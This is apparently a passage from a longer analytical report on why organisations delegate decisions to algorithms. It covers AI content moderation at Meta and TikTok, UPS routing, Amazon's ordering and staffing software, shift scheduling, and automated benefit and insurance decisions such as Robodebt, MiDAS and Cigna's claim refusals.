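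Cost pressure does not explain this change well, because the filters were already running and cost little per post. Zuckerberg justified it largely by the number of mistakes the filters made. However, Meta also relaxed its hate speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme, so politics may have mattered as much as accuracy. In most of these cases, Meta stopped making a decision unless somebody complained, which needs no extra reviewers, rather than handing the filters' work back to people.

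Meta reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, without explaining how it had calculated this. Over the same period, spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A platform that halves its removals will roughly halve its wrongful removals even if its accuracy does not improve. Social Media Today makes the same objection, and notes that Meta's own detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20%. The figures for mistakes and spam removals do not cover the same set of posts, but the comparison shows that fewer mistakes are poor evidence of a more accurate system.

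### Replacing reviewers with language models

While limiting its older filters, Meta was testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on work that reviewers did. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce the models over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its reviewers.

Meta's stated policy fits the competence explanation almost exactly. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only when it consistently outperforms existing methods. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

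heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June 2026 that gave a different motive, saving money. Language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's informants said the main aim was to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said that in its tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

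If the models are both cheaper and more accurate, Meta would adopt them under either explanation, so how it adopts them is a little more revealing. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini model to its own Muse Spark. Test results for one model do not carry over to another, so Meta's own policy would call for new tests.

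Job losses in content moderation are easier to document than the reasons for them. Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 when its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A union has sued both companies, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights.

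TikTok has cut its safety teams in Asia and Europe for two years running (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, Elton (2026) describes how dismissed moderators are fighting the change. TikTok planned a net loss of about 300 jobs in Dublin after creating 320, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

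*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms moved some of the lost work elsewhere rather than handing all of it to AI. Lower wages could explain why a company would give a reviewer's job to another reviewer in a different place, but better software cannot.

### What the error rates measure

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report twice a year on how they use automation in moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, broken down by EU language. In 2026, Meta began publishing its worldwide enforcement reports every six months instead, to match the Act's reporting schedule.

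A company's reported error rate depends heavily on how it looks for errors. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.7% of uploads, and its automated systems made 91% of these removals. It later restored 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The restored videos were 4.4% of removals, but this figure includes only the mistakes that TikTok found and corrected.

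Meta instead takes a sample of removed posts and has people judge whether each one broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the result as

precision = correct removals / all removals.

In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of all content, but with 200 billion pieces of content, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals in three months. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. Instagram's improvement coincided with the introduction of the new models and may be partly due to them. But precision covers decisions by both software and people, so readers can't tell from it which of them improved.

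Precision also doesn't count the violations a platform misses. In the worked example, a platform that removes posts only at 0.95 and has no reviewers has a precision of 97.5%, but leaves up 6,100 of the 10,000 posts that break the rules. Meta tracks missed violations separately, by estimating how common violating content is. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to events in the world.

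According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), AI tools now also help produce these estimates. If these tools share blind spots with the AI that removes posts, as Catalini and colleagues warn, the estimates will omit the violations that the moderation AI misses.

Meta's employees dispute that the new systems are working well. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which they described "skeleton teams", with some groups cut by half or two-thirds. They said the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), one told the newspaper that it had also become much harder to reach anyone at Meta who could help with a difficult case. The Oversight Board (2024), which Meta set up to review its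 moderation decisions, had already warned that systems that interpret language and context poorly can remove either too much content or too little.

These complaints are compatible with Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes, because that figure is an average. Suppose human mistakes are spread evenly across posts. If the AI makes 25% fewer mistakes than people on four-fifths of the posts and 35% more on the remaining fifth, it makes 13% fewer overall. People who write in a language the AI handles badly would be worse off, even though the system was more accurate than Meta's reviewers overall. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but coverage does not show how accurate they are in each language.

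There is little independent evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in the whole of 2025. However, the group can count only the cases it learns about, and 657 is a tiny number compared with Meta's total.

### Sparing the reviewers

Platforms also have reason to automate moderation to protect reviewers from harm. Reviewers may spend their days looking at killings and the sexual abuse of children, and many have said that the work made them ill. Meta lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to AI. An organisation could reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate or more expensive system to spare people this work. In a passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, the journalist Charles Arthur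 points out that critics condemn platforms for traumatising reviewers, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI takes over.

Some of this harm costs the platform money. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Reviewers bear much of the rest, particularly when they work for a contractor and have little power to sue.

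Meta is using AI to moderate spam, scams and fake celebrity accounts as well as the most disturbing material. A platform that automated mainly to protect its reviewers would start with the disturbing material and leave the rest to people. Meta also still needs people to look at some graphic posts, because it estimates precision from samples of everything it removes.

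## Routing, stock ordering and shift scheduling

Delivery companies pay for wasted miles and shops for unsold stock, so both have more reason than a social media platform to care whether their software decides well. Because drivers and managers work with the results every day, they often notice a bad decision in time to change it. What happens when they try to override the software shows how much authority the organisation has handed over.

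### What the software works out

A scheduling algorithm takes a list of work or a forecast of demand, constraints such as delivery deadlines or the hours each employee can work, and a cost function that scores every possible plan. It returns the lowest-scoring plan it can find, which may be a route, a stock order or a staff rota.

Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, set out the cost function behind ORION, the system that tells UPS's American drivers in what order to make their deliveries. In slightly simplified form, ORION looks for the route with the lowest total of

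travel cost + waiting cost + Σ l·T + Σ d·P.

For each customer, T is how late the driver arrives and l is the penalty for lateness. P is how far the customer falls outside their usual range of positions in the route, and d is the penalty for that. If a customer is usually between third and tenth, putting them fourteenth gives a P of 4. ORION treats deadlines as penalties rather than absolute limits, so it can accept a slightly late delivery if avoiding it would cost too much elsewhere.

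Nobody can compare all the possible routes. A driver can visit ten customers in about 3.6 million orders, and with 26 customers there are more orders than nanoseconds since the Earth formed. A typical UPS driver has well over 100 stops. UPS's ORION software cannot check every route either. It starts with a workable route, changes parts of it and keeps searching from the better versions. According to Fortune's *The shortest distance between two points* (2014), it analyses about 200,000 possibilities per route. A person comparing one per second would need more than two days of non-stop work to plan one day's deliveries.

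### A driver who knows about the school

Suppose a driver leaves the depot at 2:00 p.m. with parcels for a bakery, an office and a house. The office wants its parcel by 2:20. The depot is 10 minutes from the bakery, 15 from the office and 20 from the house. The bakery and the house are each 10 minutes from the office and 25 minutes from each other. Driving costs $1 a minute and lateness costs $2 a minute. Unloading takes no time.

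The driver knows that a school near the house finishes at 2:30 and that traffic adds 25 minutes to any visit in the next half hour, but the software has no record of this.

| Order of visits | Driving time in the system | Minutes late at the office | Cost in the system | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery, office, house | 50 | 0 | **$50** | $75 |
| Office, house, bakery | 60 | 0 | $60 | **$60** |
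| House, office, bakery | 50 | 10 | $70 | $70 |
| Office, bakery, house | 70 | 0 | $70 | $95 |
| Bakery, house, office | 60 | 25 | $110 | $185 |
| House, bakery, office | 70 | 35 | $140 | $140 |

*Bold marks the cheapest route on each measure.*

The software chooses the first route, which reaches the house at exactly 2:30. The driver can save $15 by going to the office first and reaching the house at 2:25. But the company records this as replacing a $50 route with a $60 one, so a useful override looks like a $10 mistake.

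The driver can also be wrong. If the school might be closed, overriding the route is worthwhile only when the chance of traffic is above 40%. A driver who changes the route every day out of habit will waste money in the holidays.

### ORION

UPS's first version of ORION failed in field tests. Its routes were cheap on paper, but they changed from day to day and ignored how staff had loaded the van, so drivers would have spent longer looking for parcels. It also scheduled deliveries to some businesses late in the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting parcels there. UPS stopped testing and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down. The team then added penalties for departing from the usual route, corrected the maps and discouraged left turns and zigzagging across busy streets.

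UPS rolled out the second version slowly until it was sure that the system worked. The number of drivers using it grew from 21 in 2008 to 268 in 2011, 7,150 in 2013 and 38,456 in 2015. UPS expected to reach all 55,000 by the end of 2016. Each delivery centre had to show a set improvement for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on.

ORION cost UPS about $295 million to develop and deploy, or roughly $5,400 per driver. UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year, or about $5,500 to $7,300 per driver, and to cut driving by 100 million miles a year. Over 250 working days, that is about seven miles per driver per day, in line with the six to eight miles reported in BSR's *Looking Under the Hood*. A finance group outside the project but within UPS verified the savings.

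UPS's use of routing software is better evidence for perceived competence than for delegating to cut costs, because the savings came from better decisions. UPS kept paying the drivers who used to choose the routes, and it saved money because the new routes were shorter. It also stopped when the software performed badly and expanded when the results were good. We would expect this under the cost condition, because UPS pays for its own fuel and its drivers' time.

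The cost of setting up the system did matter. Preparing one driver's route for ORION initially took about 17 days of work, mostly correcting maps, and the team had trouble justifying the expense. Management became much more interested once the team cut this to six days, a difference of about 600,000 days of work across 55,000 routes.

Many people at UPS doubted that software could improve on drivers' experience. The developers made a game in which managers tried to beat the algorithm, and took senior executives out in vans to follow its routes. They probably went to this effort because executives would not approve the system unless they believed in its routes.

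Drivers had less say. *Meet ORION* (2014), by TDU, a reform group in the drivers' union, reported that UPS wanted drivers to follow at least 85% of the planned order. Drivers could depart from it when necessary, but managers called in those who fell below the target or drove more miles than ORION had projected. TDU also described routes that crossed divided roads or went the wrong way down one-way streets. The group was campaigning against UPS's use of such technology, so it had reason to pick the worst examples. But Holland and colleagues, who worked for UPS, admit that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can beat it.

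UPS described overrides more favourably. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis, who led the project, said that people and technology worked better together than either did alone. UPS encouraged drivers to use their judgement when they could improve on the route, for example by making an extra stop when they were ahead of schedule. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can welcome good overrides and still discipline drivers for making too many. Levis told Esri that UPS measured drivers and managers on what they could control, and not on the money saved, which was a measure for head office. The driver in the school example might therefore save UPS $15 but have a worse record for the day.

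UPS has since reduced the driver's advantage. In 2016 the route was fixed once the van left. UPS says the later version recalculates the route during the day as traffic, collections and delivery orders change. An executive quoted by Supply Chain Dive said this saved a further two to four miles per driver. As the system takes in more information, drivers have fewer good reasons to override it. Drivers who rarely plan a route may also lose some of the skill that made their changes useful.

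### Amazon takes its managers' hands off the wheel

Amazon's stock buyers at first made decisions with the help of software, but later had to justify any change to the software's decisions. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* describes the early stages. Vendor managers, who dealt with the brands Amazon sold, initially used predictions of how many units to stock in each region as advice. In 2015 the programme became "Hands off the Wheel", and Amazon told managers to let the system do the work. Senior executives soon set high targets for the percentage of actions completed without human intervention.

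At first, managers could easily override the system. If a brand was about to launch an advertising campaign, a manager could order more of its products than the algorithm had forecast. The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing people familiar with the programme, reported that Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes as the software proved accurate, and required anyone who made one to justify it.

Having to justify overrides discourages managers from making them. If writing a justification takes an hour of a manager's time, worth $60, the manager has little reason to correct an order that will waste $50. The manager can still change any order, but smaller mistakes go uncorrected, much as they do when the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has to pay to reverse a subordinate's decision.

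Former staff give different reasons for Amazon's automation. Neil Ackerman, a former executive quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Amazon’s automation goes white collar*, called the algorithms "smarter than any human". Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager quoted by PYMNTS, said Amazon realised that "a lot of expensive employees" were spending time on work that should be automated. An article on Amazon's own site says the purpose was to free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs, but getting more work from the same staff is still a form of cost pressure.

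Amazon tightened the rules after the software had improved, which fits the perceived competence explanation. But its target for decisions that staff left unchanged rewarded delegation whether or not a particular decision was right. Nobody has published error rates for the software and the staff it replaced, so we cannot tell how much Amazon would have delegated to a less accurate system.

### The fight over warehouse staffing in 2026

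Amazon is trying to limit overrides of its staffing software before it has settled whether the software is better. It is testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon disputes these figures, saying they are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models.

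Many managers did not follow the recommendations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider investigation, describes managers who ignored the software, asked engineers to turn off its controls or edited time records to hide extra hours. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked to have it switched off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes.

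The managers objected that the software cut staff after brief dips in package volume and moved people away from urgent work. One complained that the software's changes left packages circulating round the warehouse instead of going through the first time. Another asked whether the software could distinguish a large, strong worker from a small 67-year-old when assigning someone to catch up on a backlog. However, managers had reason to want more staff than they needed, because a spare worker protects their own area's performance while the warehouse as a whole pays the wages.

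In internal documents, Amazon treated the overrides mainly as a compliance problem. It set enforcement as the final goal for 2026 and counted fewer manual changes as a measure of success. According to one document, Amazon could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement.

This argument has some merit. If a manager keeps ten people in an area where the software recommended eight, nobody learns how eight would have coped. But Amazon could find out by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results with other shifts, without first taking the decision away from every manager. It would need to count late packages, injuries and resignations as well as hours, or the software would look better just for using fewer people.

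Amazon disputes the premise of the report. It says it is testing the tools in a small number of warehouses, managers remain responsible for staffing, and an early planning document does not describe how the system works now. But according to a profile of Kamnani, an Amazon software engineer, on the company's own site, a labour-planning platform for more than 100 sorting centres is moving the organisation towards fully autonomous planning.

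The case gives mixed evidence about motive. The projected savings are large and the managers doubt the software, which suggests cost pressure. But the people promoting enforcement seem to believe that the algorithm is better and that managers are spoiling its results. Within one organisation, people at headquarters can have high confidence in an algorithm's competence while warehouse staff have very little.

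### When overrides help

Field studies give some idea of which side is likely to be right in such disputes. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) studied a supermarket chain whose software recommended stock orders that store managers could change. It compared orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations across five stores.

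Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software did not account for the labour cost of shelving goods or the extra sales from keeping shelves full. For example, if staff can shelve 200 cases a day and the software orders 150 for Thursday and 250 for Saturday, the last 50 cases on Saturday need overtime at $1 each. A manager who moves them to Thursday saves $50 in overtime and, if storing a case costs 5 cents a day, adds $5 in storage costs. The software's calculation would include the storage cost but not the overtime saving.

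van Donselaar and colleagues conclude that the managers added value, although they inferred this from patterns in the orders rather than from an experiment. They then built a method that imitated the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock levels. The managers had found what was missing from the cost function, but software could apply the correction more consistently once it was there.

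*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found the opposite overall result at a car spare-parts retailer. The experiment let merchants, the staff who manage the product range, override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They helped with products whose sales were still growing, but did more harm with mature and declining ones.

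The difference between products makes sense because a new part has little sales history, so a merchant who knows which cars are becoming popular may have better information than the tool. An older part has years of sales data, so the merchant has less to add. A company could therefore allow overrides for new products and restrict them for old ones. Restricting them for all products would save the merchants' time but also block the overrides that were right.

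Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied packing at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022). An algorithm told warehouse workers which box to use and how to arrange the items. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on average these departures made packing slower. Some workers did so because they had better information, for example when they could see that a soft item would squash into a smaller box. Others found the recommended arrangement too difficult and took a larger box.

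The researchers trained a new algorithm to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and recommend a larger one from the start for some of those packages. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The old instructions used less space in theory, but this helped little if a worker spent time trying to follow them and then switched to a larger box.

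A high override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing why people made the changes. Laboratory experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that some people reject good software after seeing it make a mistake, but the supermarket managers were correcting a real omission. A low rate can also mislead, and not only when reviewers leave the files unread. The pharmacy managers in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* did not use their new authority over prices for the first two months, which could have been mistaken for agreement with head office's prices.

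### Shift scheduling

Staff rotas raise a different problem, because a schedule that saves the employer money can leave employees worse off. Suppose a shop opens for eight hours and needs two people most of the time, but four between noon and 2 p.m. The shop pays for 32 hours of work if all four work a full day, but only 20 if software can assign two of them two-hour shifts. At $15 an hour, this saves $180 a day. The two people on short shifts earn $30 each and may spend nearly as long travelling as working.

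Changing hours from week to week also moves risk from employers to workers. Suppose a shop needs an employee for 20 hours in a quiet week and 40 in a busy one, but used to schedule 30 hours every week for $450. In a quiet week, it paid $150 for hours it did not need. If software matches hours to demand, the employee earns $300 in the quiet week and $600 in the busy one. Average pay over the two weeks is the same, but the employee has to cover rent in both and cannot easily take a second job while staying free for 40 hours.

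Retailers have reasons both to go further in this direction and to hold back. *Future of grocery store labor* (2024) notes that likely increases in minimum wages push shops to keep staffing low, while competition from online shopping makes good service in the store more important. Scheduling software can count wages much more easily than it can count sales lost because the only assistant on duty was new to the job.

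*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at Gap, the American clothing retailer, that tested whether more stable schedules would cost the firm money. The researchers randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas to a package of changes and used the other nine for comparison. Stores with the package aimed for more consistent shift times from day to day and week to week, offered some part-time staff a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week, and let staff swap shifts through an app. All 28 stores had already stopped using on-call shifts and begun giving two weeks' notice of schedules, so the experiment measured the effect of going beyond those reforms.

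In the 2018 report, sales rose by 7% and labour productivity (sales per hour worked) rose by 5%. A later analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), found that sales rose by only 3.3%, but hours worked fell by 1.8%, so productivity still rose by 5.1%.

If a store sells $100,000 of clothes a week with 1,000 hours of labour at $15 an hour, a 1.8% cut in hours saves $270 a week. If the store keeps 40% of each extra sale after paying for the clothes, a 3.3% rise in sales brings in another $1,320. Software that minimised wages for a fixed sales forecast would count the $270 but not the $1,320, because it would treat sales as independent of who was working and how reliable their hours were.

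The experiment did not compare software with human schedulers, and 28 stores is a small sample. The stores also introduced several changes together, so we cannot tell which one raised sales. But the experiment is good evidence that low wages per forecast customer were a poor measure of Gap's costs. Volatile schedules may have survived because a retailer can see its wage bill every week but has no similar figure for lost sales. If so, cost pressure can lead a firm to delegate even when delegation costs it money, as long as the savings are easier to see than the losses.

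Gap's schedules were unstable partly because customer demand changed, but also because head office changed promotions and deliveries at short notice and stores had to find people to do the work. Better forecasts of customer numbers would not have fixed the problem of head office's late changes. Software that adjusted the rota after every change would have made the changes cheaper for head office, but staff would have had to rearrange their week each time.

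## Benefit and insurance claims, where others pay for the errors

A benefits agency that wrongly demands money back from a claimant, or an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, is better off until somebody corrects the mistake. When an error favours an organisation, the organisation's borne share (the fraction of the harm it pays for) can be negative. If a check finds such an error, the organisation pays for the review and also has to pay the claim.

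### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's income. Employers report pay to the tax office annually. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the two to find people who had under-reported their earnings. In 2015 it began using the tax figures to raise debts without confirming them with employers. To avoid a debt, recipients had to show that the figures were misleading. This scheme became known as Robodebt.

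The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department checked declared income. The department divided a person's annual pay evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared for each one. If the average was higher, it asked the person to explain. If the person could not show that the declared figure was right, the department demanded that they repay any benefit they would not have been entitled to on the averaged income.

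Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $150 in that fortnight. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other half.

| | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 13 working fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
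| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | $600 | $175 |
| Overpayment for the year | $0 | $5,525 |

With the 10% penalty the department often added, this person would be billed about $6,078 despite owing nothing. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, and hid it during the half of the year they were on benefit, would have the same annual pay but would owe $5,525, so the department could not distinguish the two from annual pay alone. It often averaged pay over the employment dates the employer gave, which would have avoided the false debt if those dates were right, but they were not always accurate.

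Uneven earnings are common among people who move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, said experts had long known this.

Before Robodebt, staff used averaging only occasionally, and often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers used to examine the file and could require information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep.

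### The savings and the warnings

The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, but its staff had reviewed only about 20,000 cases for each of those years. It planned to move most of the process online and involve its staff as little as possible. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the government budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion by 2022.

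The department had evidence in 2014 that averaging was inaccurate. Its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated from averages differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, so this does not mean 95% of people owed nothing. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60% of its cases would end in debts that were probably wrong. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, then learned that it would not go to her.

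Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had also advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal. In the version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015, Human Services stated that it would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

Later warnings also had little effect. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful in one recipient's case, but the department neither appealed nor changed the rule for everyone else. In 2018 Social Services paid a law firm for advice on averaging but left the advice in draft. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful.

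The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.75 billion. Robodebt saved only an estimated A$406 million, less than a tenth of the forecast, and cost A$971 million to run and unwind. The department had overestimated both the number of debts and their size, and it had to hire many temporary staff to deal with people who could not use the online system. Cost pressure can therefore explain why the government adopted Robodebt, but only because the government expected savings, most of which it never received. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such forecasts and publish the rules their automated systems apply.

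### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find claimants guilty of fraud without a person looking at the case. According to the University of Michigan (2024), MiDAS was meant to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and increase revenue.

The agency has not published the decision rule. Lawsuits allege that the rule included poor assumptions, such as taking an employer's word that a worker had quit when the employer had laid the worker off, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency demanded the benefits back plus a 400% fine, so if a claimant who had received $2,000 did not challenge a false accusation, the state could collect $10,000 before interest.

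Claimants had to challenge the finding themselves, and many were badly placed to do so. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud (FOX 17, 2016).

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counted 53,633 cases flagged as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The agency later reviewed them in two batches with very different error rates.

| | Decided by software alone | Decided by software with some staff involvement |
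|---|---|---|
| Cases | 22,427 | About 28,000 |
| Reviewed by May 2017 | All | About half |
| Reversed, as a share of those reviewed | 93% | 44% to 47.5% |

*The range in the last row reflects different figures from the Associated Press and the agency.*

The 93% figure, which the Associated Press (2017) attributes to a review requested by a member of Congress, covers only the first batch. If the unreviewed half of the second batch had the same error rate as the reviewed half, the agency was wrong in about two-thirds of cases across both batches.

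The gap between the batches suggests that even limited staff involvement prevented many false accusations. But nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the software may have decided the harder cases alone. The error rate with staff involved was still far too high for accusations of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) presented it as progress that reviewers had confirmed 52.5% of the cases they examined that year.

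By May 2017, employees were again investigating and deciding the agency's fraud cases (Associated Press, 2017). The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, less than half of the $47 million that MiDAS had cost. According to the University of Michigan, the settlement would refund claimants, who had waited nearly nine years, more than the full amount that the agency had falsely said they owed.

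### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flag combinations that Cigna's rules do not cover. A Cigna doctor then signs the refusals in batches. ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and that one doctor refused about 60,000 in a month.

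At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna allowed about four minutes for a different decision, whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group. At four minutes each, the refusals would take 20,000 hours. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the faster method costs $15,000 and the slower one $3 million. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* described the work as "click and submit".

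Cigna has said it built the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine procedures. According to The Hospitalist, it also says the technology checks whether doctors submitted the right codes. If so, opening the patient's file might rarely change the answer. The 1.2-second reviews are strong evidence that Cigna's doctors did not assess individual patients, but they do not show how many refusals were wrong.

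Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. The California plaintiffs allege that the company broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, describes a case still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. No court had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

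The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to refuse care in breach of their insurance agreements. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says it uses the estimate as a guide and not to decide coverage.

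In February 2025 a judge let some of the claims proceed. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, those claims are based on UnitedHealth's promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The main question is therefore who made the decisions, much as it was in the German dispute over SCHUFA's credit scores. Either side could win on that point regardless of how accurate nH Predict was compared with the physicians.

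The case has moved slowly. UnitedHealth tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs, and the court refused. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. By August UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence. The plaintiffs argued in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that the deadline for doing so had passed more than a year earlier.

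A Senate investigation has gone further than the courts. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. According to the American Hospital Association's summary (2024), it found that between 2019 and 2022 all three insurers refused requests for care after a hospital stay far more often than requests for other care. The association has an interest in the dispute because hospitals lose money when insurers refuse to pay, but its summary matches the others.

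The staff also found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose every year while the company was automating the process, according to Axios (2024). They concluded that the insurers were deliberately refusing this care to increase profits. The timing fits that conclusion, because automation makes each refusal cheaper, but the company could instead have tightened its rules for other reasons. The higher rate also does not show how many of the extra refusals were wrong. A Democrat and a Republican have since demanded records from the same three companies, after new reports by a government inspector (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

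### Why few appeals make errors cheap

American health insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed against about 0.2% of these refusals, according to federal data cited by PBS.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a claim for an amount A. Let p be the chance that the patient appeals, r the chance that the appeal succeeds and k the cost to the insurer of handling it. On average, the insurer gains

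A − p·(r·A + k)

from its mistake. If the claim is for $500, 90% of appeals succeed and each one costs $300 to handle, the gain is $500 − $750·p. With an appeal rate of 0.2%, the insurer keeps $498.50 of the $500. People with good cases probably appeal more often than others, but even at ten times the rate the insurer keeps $485. It loses money on a wrongful refusal only if more than two-thirds of patients appeal.

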